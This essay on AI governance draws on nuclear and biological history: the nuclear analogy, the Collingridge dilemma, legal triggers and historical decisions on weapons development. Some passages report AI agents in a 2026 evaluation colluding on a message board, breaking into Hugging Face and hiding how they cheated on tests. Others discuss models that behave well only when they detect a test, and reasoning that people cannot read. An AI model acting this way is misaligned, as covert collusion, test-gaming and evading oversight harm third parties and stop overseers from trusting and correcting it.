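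Whether the main powers agree to restrain a technology depends on how much they would give up by doing so, as well as on how dangerous they think it is. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons came more easily because some powerful states thought those weapons were less effective than others they had. Autonomous weapons look more useful, and in December 2021, after eight years of UN talks on them, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

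The nuclear powers did agree, but late. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from third countries. Governments that can't get such an agreement can only make rules at home and impose measures alone or with allies, such as export controls on AI chips.

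### Four technologies compared

The table applies the six questions to nuclear technology and to three emerging technologies. Some entries, especially those for cryptography, are judgements based on thin evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left code-making and code-breaking out of their data because these support weapons but are not themselves weapons. They expected most of the technologies they left out to be widely used, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones.

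| Question | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI | Engineered biology | Cryptographic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input? | Yes, fissile material | Partly: training needs advanced chips, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing | Mostly no | No |
| Visible from outside? | Plants often are, their purpose is not | Doubtful for hidden data centres | Rarely | No |
| Easy to distinguish? | No | No | No | No |
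| Widely used? | No | Yes, increasingly | Rarely by armed forces, widely in the economy | Yes |
| Main developers | States | Firms | Universities, firms and states | Universities, firms and states |
| Do the main powers agree? | Largely, since the 1960s, on stopping the spread | Not yet | On banning weapons, but not on inspections | No: governments want to break codes as well as protect their own |
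| Most promising tools | Control of materials, with inspections | Control of chips, and duties on firms | Rules for laboratories and suppliers | Careful disclosure, and replacement of weak systems |

The ranking resembles one the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2006, with nuclear weapons the most open to control, cyber weapons the least, and biological weapons in between. Harris and colleagues stress that biological weapons fall in the middle partly because the last steps are difficult. Making a dangerous pathogen has become cheaper and easier, but turning it into a weapon and spreading it effectively are still harder than most people believe.

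Cryptography differs most from the nuclear case, because defenders need the dangerous research. Users trust a cipher because capable people have tried to break it and failed. In 1997 the American standards agency, NIST, began looking for a new cipher to protect government information. Cryptographers around the world submitted 15 candidates, and the agency chose one after extensive public comment. If a government kept code-breaking research secret, like bomb design, it would lose the main way of finding out which ciphers are safe.

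Secrecy had already failed once to control cryptography. *Restricting dangerous research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts how the American government had a near-monopoly on advanced civilian cryptography until academics published the RSA algorithm in 1978. Code-breaking may now be starting to depend on scarce inputs, though. If the best code-breaking increasingly comes from frontier AI systems, it will require the same chips as they do, at least until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model.

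### The dispute over the nuclear analogy for AI

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is general-purpose, privately developed and made of software, and that each of these traits removes something nuclear control relied on. The same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve toxin, so there is no separate dangerous machine to ban. Firms in many countries have the talent and know-how. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training on harmful data. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its possible consequences but treats how fast AI spreads as the key difference.

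Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Any sign of military use would lie inside the system's code, and they expect states to refuse to show rivals that code for fear of what else it might reveal. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities. Klyman and Piliero favour the same approach and cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, under this approach, states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for intellectual property theft, but it makes limits on behaviour a poor answer to a catastrophic risk, where the first violation could kill millions.

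Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to the nuclear frame on practical grounds. They think it raises expectations too high and draws attention away from sector-specific rules.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, look to the Baruch Plan for lessons and still give a long list of differences between early nuclear technology and AI:

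- **Developers.** States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Firms lead in AI, and will probably push it forward whatever governments do.
- **Secrecy.** Governments guarded nuclear technology closely, while AI research is international and largely public.
- **Spread.** Between 1943 and 1951 few places had nuclear technology, and its economic value was unclear. AI is already in use around the world and is easier to enter.
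- **Grasping the danger.** Anyone can see why a bomb is dangerous. Accident risks from AI are subtler, and some sound fantastic.
- **Preventing accidents.** Bombs and power stations do not adapt or learn, so their accidents are probably easier to prevent.
- **Verification.** Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments, and controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts little other industry.
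- **Military value.** More nuclear weapons add little once a state can reliably strike back after an attack. AI has no obvious ceiling of this kind.

The historical setting was also different. The bomb arrived at the end of a catastrophic war, and the destruction of two cities showed what it could do. The powers that negotiated had just been allies, but their political and economic systems were incompatible, and they knew less about one another than today's great powers do. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that agreement would be easier now because the interests of modern rivals were less directly opposed. That judgement has probably become less accurate since then than anything else on their list. The difference in how clearly people can see the danger has also narrowed, because AI systems have now attacked real people and organisations during tests, though nothing comparable to Hiroshima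 has happened.

Defenders of the comparison reply that AI also has a physical side, since training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few countries can make. Sastry and colleagues, in work that Hatz reviews, argue that chips are easier for governments to control than data or algorithms because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms treaties, thinks that focusing on chips could make an AI treaty no harder to verify than the nuclear agreements inspectors have handled before. Even Klyman and Piliero grant that governments can control computing power, and they estimate that the United States and China have more than two thirds of it.

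A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes the idea furthest. It would let countries keep using AI chips as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them for banned training. Otherwise, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

According to the hardware argument, AI depends on chips, which are scarce and which inspectors can count. Counting chips does much less to address distinguishability and integration. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer ordinary customers' questions, and those customers now include much of the economy. Sastry and colleagues also concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no real nuclear parallel.

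Controls on chips can therefore affect who trains the next frontier model, but not who runs an earlier one that its developer has already released. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that anyone could download many models one generation behind the best. The best open-weight models were still only months behind in late 2026, so the controls delay access to frontier capabilities only briefly unless they also apply to developers who release models.

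Whether nuclear-style governance suits AI also depends on the system. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that it may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model. A system can move from the first group to the second as its cost falls.

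### What the comparison is good for

Hatz reviewed how researchers use the nuclear comparison in work on AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web by keyword for English-language work, then found further titles in the reference lists. The review included studies that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. It excluded work that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to cover particular uses of AI. The remaining 43 studies covered four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

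Much of this work does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some writers borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction to a world in which rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects. Others use nuclear history as a warning, as when Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Nuclear history can also widen the range of policies considered. The Baruch Plan was official American policy, so an equally ambitious proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as unthinkable.

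This is a fair answer to critics who think a list of differences settles the matter. But Hatz's selection of studies favours the comparison, because people who think it useless seldom write studies that draw lessons from nuclear history. The review also doesn't show whether the researchers' advice would work, only how they use the analogy. The most optimistic group of studies concerns domestic safety rules, where writers can draw on aviation, medicines and finance as well as nuclear power. An official who wants a policy tool to copy will probably find a better one among these rules than in the history of arms control.

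### Learning from a single history

Nobody can compare nuclear history with a world without the NPT, and it is disputed whether some policies slowed or sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Trager notes that critics blame the policy of sharing peaceful nuclear technology for weapons programmes that would not otherwise have existed. If they are right, part of the system credited with restraint helped nuclear weapons spread.

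Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to give the outcome less weight and to study how the people involved took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies. For example, General Groves's reluctance to accept that Germany had no bomb is useful evidence of how the head of a large project treats unwelcome intelligence, whatever happened afterwards.

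The single history also contains many smaller cases. Montgomery cites a count of at least 14 times that governments and suppliers passed on sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. The recipients often got less out of it than one would expect. These cases are enough to look for patterns in what helped or hindered the recipients, but too few for precise estimates.

Comparing two technologies under the same governments also helps. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, while their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were stalling. The Soviets wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it harmless. Relations between the two countries were the same in both negotiations, so the technology is a more likely reason for the different outcomes.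 The comparison is imperfect, since the two sides may also have cared more about missiles.

The answers for nuclear technology look more settled in hindsight than they were at the time. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers are about the future of AI today. In 1946 nobody knew that nuclear technology would stay in a few isolated plants. If small reactors had spread to ships, factories and towns everywhere, inspections would have been much harder to accept. Officials who apply the six questions to a young technology are partly forecasting, so they should ask the questions again every few years.

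## Choosing when to act: before or after the field has settled

Asking the same questions again in a few years helps only if the government can still change the technology by then. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that it often can't, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government could steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Then "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

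Collingridge illustrated this dilemma with the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could still have changed the car's design and use easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Later the harm was obvious, but too much else depended on cars to change them easily.

### Keeping decisions correctable

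Collingridge advised governments to make decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He meant that people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage in the meantime. In practice this means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling list four features that he treated as warning signs: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle and system-built tower blocks.

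Croy objects that correctability costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy argues more modestly that officials usually have some ability to predict and should make sure that at least some of the options under development are correctable.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) complain that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late". They also warn that his criteria, taken seriously, could stop new technologies altogether. This is a problem for catastrophic risks, because a mistake that kills millions can never count as small. The criteria still help officials choose between versions of a technology. For example, an AI system that runs only on its developer's servers is much easier to correct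 than an open-weight model.

The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that governments have controlled many new technologies well because even new machines often do harm in familiar ways. A regulator can predict what an exhaust gas will do without fully understanding the engine. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts its safety record as a success. The danger is concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. His verdict does not cover the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. He also puts AI among the hard cases, because the name covers many different capabilities and rules written for all of them can easily miss their target.

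### How to tell whether a field has settled

The late stage of the dilemma begins with consolidation, when a field's methods, firms, suppliers and interests have settled and become hard to change. Sunk investment is the most visible part of consolidation. A plant built for one process loses much of its value if the government demands another, so its owners resist. By the time the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb, the United States had spent heavily on Oak Ridge and Hanford, and it continued its own project.

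Standards tie more people to the same design, because laws, contracts and training courses refer to it. Suppliers and customers then build products around it, so changing one technology means changing many others. Parson points out that the benefits of an innovation usually arrive early and go to identifiable people, while the harms arrive later and are widely spread. The people who would lose from a rule therefore tend to organise and lobby before those it would protect. National prestige makes change harder still once governments treat the technology as a contest, because competitors concentrate on improving the existing design and stop looking for alternatives.

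Forecasts can speed this up. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners feared shortages more than waste, so they built for a high forecast of demand. Consumers responded to the extra supply by using more, which made the forecast look correct. Companies that build AI data centres ahead of demand could be in a similar circle.

Officials can look for a sign of each kind of consolidation. The last row of the table adds Collingridge's own test, which is how easily people can correct a mistake. The entries for AI are rough judgements.

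| What settles | Sign to look for | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Owners would lose most of the value of their plant if the rules changed | Advanced for data centres, less so for training methods |
| Standards | Laws, contracts and tests all assume one design | Early |
| Suppliers and customers | Many other products would have to change too | Advanced and growing |
| Lobbies | Bills fail or shrink when the affected firms object | Mixed: light rules pass, heavy ones do not |
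| National prestige | Politicians describe slowing down as losing to a rival | Advanced in the United States |
| Ease of correction | A known fault takes months or years to fix everywhere | Good for systems on company servers, poor for open-weight models |

The entry on lobbies is based partly on American votes. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety policies. But Winter and Bullock wrote in *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), an essay on AI governance, that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law in the United States or Europe.

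*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes how rivalry with China came up at a September Senate hearing on AI agents. Senator Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked.

Standards for testing are much less settled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for regulation in June and found that most of what a testing regime would need did not yet exist, including agreed thresholds and institutions to carry out the assessments. A government can still shape these standards easily, but would find it much harder to impose a rule that left data centres idle.

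Some technical options may also soon disappear. Many AI systems reason in written text before they act, and people can often read that text to check what the systems are doing. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, urged senators to preserve this ability. He said researchers studying one OpenAI model in 2025 had already seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand. If developers build products around reasoning that nobody can read, a later rule requiring readable reasoning would force them to redesign those products.

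### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the chance of danger affects the best time to act. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is, it does harm worth 1,000 unless someone controls it. Control costs 50.

A government that acts now pays the 50 whether or not the danger is real, and it removes 80 per cent of the harm. A government that waits for certainty pays the 50 only if evidence confirms the danger, but by then the field has consolidated and control removes only 30 per cent. The government can also spend 10 now on preparation, such as hiring experts, collecting information and drafting rules. Control then still waits for confirmation, but it removes 70 per cent of the harm. If *p* is the chance that the technology is dangerous, the expected costs are:

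| Strategy | Expected cost | At *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000*p* | 100 |
| Act now | 50 + 200*p* | 70 |
| Wait for certainty | (50 + 700)*p* = 750*p* | 75 |
| Prepare, then control if needed | 10 + (50 + 300)*p* = 10 + 350*p* | 45 |

Preparing and waiting cost the same when 10 + 350*p* = 750*p*, so *p* = 2.5 per cent. Preparing and acting now cost the same when 10 + 350*p* = 50 + 200*p*, so *p* = 26.7 per cent. Preparing is therefore cheapest if the chance of danger is between 2.5 and about 27 per cent. Waiting is cheapest below that range, and acting now is cheapest above it.

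The result at 10 per cent is fairly robust. Acting now becomes cheaper than preparing only if late control costs more than 300. Preparation also remains the better choice as long as it lets late control remove more than 45 per cent of the harm. Winter and Bullock favour a similar strategy for AI, because governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. They also argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation. The example doesn't support that, since preparation is no longer the best choice once it costs more than 35.

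For a catastrophic risk, the example's most serious omission is that the first proof of danger may be the catastrophe itself, when control would come too late to reduce the harm. If a dangerous technology has more than about a 38 per cent chance of revealing its danger this way, acting now has a lower expected loss than preparing. The example also assumes that officials know *p*, that they will use the powers they have prepared, and that no other country will continue developing the technology.

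It also assumes that governments can become certain just by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by scaling up. Scaling up reveals a technology's effects but may be impossible to reverse, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. They consider a regulator facing a firm that may know more about the technology and either bears too little of the harm or gains too much from success. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. This limit caps how far the firm can scale up in each period, and the regulator sets it based on new evidence. The firm may choose to go slower than the cap so that it can still stop if bad news arrives, and in the model this caution never leaves society worse off on average. But the model assumes that there is only one firm and that the regulator can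 measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap perfectly.

The value of waiting also varies by field. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting to act on climate policy can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. With realistic climate figures, early action is usually better because emissions are so hard to reverse. For AI, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to set aside time for safety research. Delaying the research is worthwhile only if stronger models make it more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. The delay also leaves people less protected in the meantime.

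### What early rules get wrong

In the worked example, acting early costs 50 and always hits its target, but real rules often miss theirs. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Rules can also be too narrow. Parson notes that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work, because small technical advances put their work outside the legal definitions.

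The lost benefits can be very large. Winter and Bullock think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution by keeping dirtier power stations in use. Parson cites estimates that radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident will eventually kill about 4,000 people, while coal-fired power killed 13,200 in the United States in 2010 alone. These figures are strong evidence that safety rules can cause deaths, but weaker evidence against acting early, because much of the regulatory burden on American nuclear power came in the 1970s and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when the industry was already building plants.

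Early rules may also protect the companies leading at the time. A large developer can spread the cost of testing and paperwork over more customers than a new one can. The leading companies also help to write the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals within eight days of each other in 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's proposal would not let an outside evaluator block the release of a model, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse it. Industry proposals can still be good, but a company is unlikely to suggest duties that it would find harder to meet than its competitors would.

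### Triggers, sunset clauses and standing powers

Governments can reduce these drawbacks by writing rules that are easier to correct. One such rule uses a trigger, an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that brings a prepared measure into force. For example, a law might require stronger security at a company once tests showed that its model could guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. Until then, the law would cost the company almost nothing. Legislators can also debate the trigger before any particular company has a product at stake.

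A badly chosen trigger goes out of date. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Winter and Bullock, legislators probably added this threshold to reassure small companies that the law would never reach them. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore suggest that legislators let an agency define which models a law covers, since it can update a number much faster than they can. However, an agency is less accountable to voters.

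Triggers based on a model's behaviour also depend on the quality of the tests. A model that detects a test and behaves well during it may never set off the trigger. A safer design would apply the stricter rule unless the developer can show that the model is below the danger level, though this brings back some of the drawbacks of acting early.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits the damage from a bad early rule, because the rule's supporters have to make the case for it again with better evidence. But it also gives opponents a date to aim for, and by then the industry may be larger and better organised. A rule that lapses may never return, since passing a new one can be difficult. In 2023 the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law, and the New START treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. Where a lapse could be catastrophic,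 a compulsory review is probably better than automatic expiry.

A standing power is legal authority that officials can use without waiting for new legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed one for AI in a 2026 draft bill. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models, and if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

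Going through a court takes time but makes abuse of power harder. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, citing a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They concede that a government might need those broader powers in a real emergency. Powers to collect information and test models are much harder to abuse, so a government can reasonably adopt them first.

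### Whether rules tighten only after shocks

Many people in policy, including several of the officials and experts whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed, expect governments to act only after a disaster. Nuclear history partly supports this view. Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress had put nuclear materials and information under a civilian commission, although the 1946 negotiations on international control failed. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main nuclear suppliers then agreed on common export rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large enrichment programme while accepting regular inspections, and the IAEA then gained wider powers to inspect.

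In at least one of these cases, some of the work began before the shock. A group of supplier states had been drafting a list of controlled nuclear goods since 1971, three years before the Indian test. Reform could also be slow after a shock. Governments did not agree on the model for the IAEA's wider powers until 1997.

Governments and scientists have sometimes acted before a disaster, however. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and governments concluded the NPT ten years later without a nuclear disaster in between, though the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably added urgency. In the 1970s, biologists accepted a moratorium on early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, before any accident had happened. Parson attributes such cases partly to public funders' control over research and to the small, close networks of scientists involved.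 Those conditions are much weaker in commercial AI.

The most recent test is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, testified to the Senate that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. He said the agents also spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the tests.

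*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported OpenAI's acknowledgement of the break-in on 22 July. The next day Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent evaluation of frontier AI. The bill predated the break-in, since its discussion draft was already seven weeks old, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post. Trahan had written that she supported the draft because of the announcement of the Mythos model's cyber abilities, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for mandatory testing in June, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A demonstration of the technology's abilities had therefore persuaded at least one legislator to act before the break-in.

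The break-in mainly led to investigations under existing law. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported in early August that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. A Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also opened inquiries. In September a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The law was broad enough to let the group challenge conduct that its drafters could hardly have foreseen, although broad computer-crime laws have also been used against the wrong people.

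A shock can also draw attention to the wrong cause. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing the break-in as the work of "rogue" agents, because this draws investigators away from how OpenAI's managers designed and ran the evaluation. A law that treats rogue agents as the cause would probably regulate how models behave, while one that treats the managers' decisions as the cause would regulate how companies test models.

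Some shocks lead governments to speed up a technology's development. At the September hearing, several senators worried that tighter limits would give China the lead, even as they discussed an accident at an American company. President Harry Truman responded to the first Soviet atomic bomb test, in August 1949, by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

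## Deciding whether, by whom and in what form to develop it

Truman gave that order against the advice of his government's senior nuclear scientists. It was a development decision, a deliberate government choice to speed up, slow, redirect, take over or forgo work on a technology. Governments have tried at least six options with nuclear or biological technology.

| Choice | What the government does | Case |
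|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | Pays whatever speed requires | The atomic bomb, 1942; the hydrogen bomb, 1950 |
| State monopoly | Reserves the work for itself | American nuclear technology, 1946–54 |
| Renunciation | Gives the technology up | American biological weapons, 1969 |
| Moratorium | Halts defined work for a set time or until set conditions are met | Plutonium reprocessing, 1976–77 |
| Licensed private work | Lets companies go ahead under conditions | Laser enrichment, 2012 and 2026 |
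| Redirected funding | Pays for a safer version | Fuel for research reactors, from 1978 |

A government also has to decide what it wants other countries to do. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton describes three strategies that advanced nuclear states have followed: develop a technology and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it under conditions, or refrain from developing it and urge others to do the same. The United States has used all three.

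### Crash programmes

By Ord's figures, the American bomb effort spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, 120 times as much. The main change between the two periods was in political commitment. Japan's programme grew to only about 100 researchers, and the Soviet one had some 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Neither came close to building a bomb during the war.

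Much of the money went toward finishing sooner. Nobody knew which way of producing fissile material would work, so the managers paid for several at once, along with two kinds of bomb. The uranium and plutonium bombs needed entirely different work, yet the teams finished the first of each within three days. A government with more time could have tried the methods in turn and spent far less.

Supporters of the programme feared a German bomb, while sceptics worried about taking scientists away from weapons that were sure to work. Neither side decided in advance what would justify stopping the programme. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but hardly anyone followed him.

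The American government debated the hydrogen bomb more fully. In October 1949 a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran American nuclear work, on whether to begin a crash programme to build it. The panel thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed making that effort. They argued that the weapon's power had no upper limit, so it would mainly serve to kill civilians, and that the existing atomic bombs could already deter an attack.

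Six of them wanted the United States never to build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed asking other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought outsiders could probably detect a violation, because a country would have to test the weapon.

Supporters, including the physicist Edward Teller and the military chiefs, replied that the Soviet Union might go ahead anyway. Truman agreed. The United States set off its first full-scale thermonuclear device, about 800 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later and a design comparable to the American one in 1955.

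Soviet physicists had started work before Truman's order. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could still have waited safely, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have caught up quickly. Restraint alone probably would not have stopped Stalin, but Truman could probably have spent some months exploring the pledge at little military risk.

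### Monopoly, renunciation and deferral

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the American government a monopoly on nuclear technology. A new commission owned all fissile material and the plants that made it, and officials could not share the technology even with Britain, which had helped to develop it. Supporters hoped the monopoly would keep the bomb from spreading, while critics thought it would hold back nuclear power and offend allies. It did little to delay the bomb's spread, as the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence and made exports possible.

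President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited research to defence. His advisers argued that germs were slow and unpredictable as weapons and that the United States could deter attacks with nuclear ones. They added that perfecting a cheap weapon would show poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind.

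Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992.

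The renunciation was still a sound decision for the United States, because its security didn't depend on having these weapons or on Soviet honesty. But it didn't remove the danger to everyone else. A government can safely give up a technology alone if it has little use for it, but if it would need the technology to match a rival, it also has to know what the rival is doing.

The American halt to reprocessing had a more mixed effect on other countries. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and India had used plutonium separated this way in its 1974 test. President Gerald Ford announced a temporary moratorium on domestic reprocessing in 1976, and Jimmy Carter extended it indefinitely the next year. Both hoped that other countries would follow. Opponents expected uranium to run short and wanted to reuse the plutonium as fuel. According to Acton, Ford also had a budgetary motive,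 because the plant affected needed a subsidy.

France, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union did not follow. In Britain, a judge held an inquiry in 1977 into a planned reprocessing plant and concluded that the plant would help nonproliferation because foreign customers would not need plants of their own. Japan, the most important customer, had said it would build its own plant anyway, and later did.

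Most countries with nuclear power have nevertheless chosen not to reprocess. American policy may have encouraged them, but the cost probably mattered more, and restraint lasts longer when a technology is unprofitable. Uranium stayed plentiful, and when President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, no American company built a commercial plant.

### Laser enrichment: a civilian decision taken early

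Nearly all enrichment plants today use centrifuges. Engineers have tried for decades to replace them with lasers, and the leading method, SILEX, comes from the Australian company Silex Systems. Much of its design is secret, but *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (Snyder, 2016) models how it probably works. Operators mix uranium hexafluoride, a uranium gas, with a lighter carrier gas and let the mixture expand in a jet, which makes it very cold. An infrared laser then sets the molecules containing uranium-235 vibrating, while largely leaving those with uranium-238 alone. Molecules that aren't vibrating tend to clump with the carrier gas. The vibrating ones stay separate and drift out of the jet more readily, so the plant can collect gas slightly richer in uranium-235.

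For a long time, governments seemed to have no need to worry about this technology. USEC, which the American government had created to run its enrichment business, abandoned its own laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, and dropped SILEX in 2003. General Electric bought the rights to SILEX in 2006. In 2009 its joint venture with Hitachi asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, for permission to build a commercial plant in North Carolina.

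The company stood to make large profits, but Acton expected consumers to gain much less. Enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so consumers would save little even if it were free. The argument has since shifted to security of supply. American reactors use about 13 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, while domestic plants produce about 4.8 million, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, an article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Much of the rest has come from Russia.

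A country could hide a laser plant more easily than a centrifuge plant. NTI cites a 2016 estimate that a plant smaller than a basketball court could make 30 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year. That contains 27 kilograms of uranium-235, just above the 25 kilograms from which the IAEA assumes a bomb could be made. The plant might also use less electricity and need fewer stages, giving outsiders less to detect and less time to react.

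*SILEX*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes another difficulty, which is that equipment for laser enrichment is harder to control. Suppliers tightly control the special steel or carbon-fibre rotors that a centrifuge programme needs, but hospitals and factories also buy powerful lasers and precision optics. A laser plant would still need uranium hexafluoride, which inspectors already track. CSIS considers the method far beyond terrorists' abilities, so the worry is about states with advanced industries.

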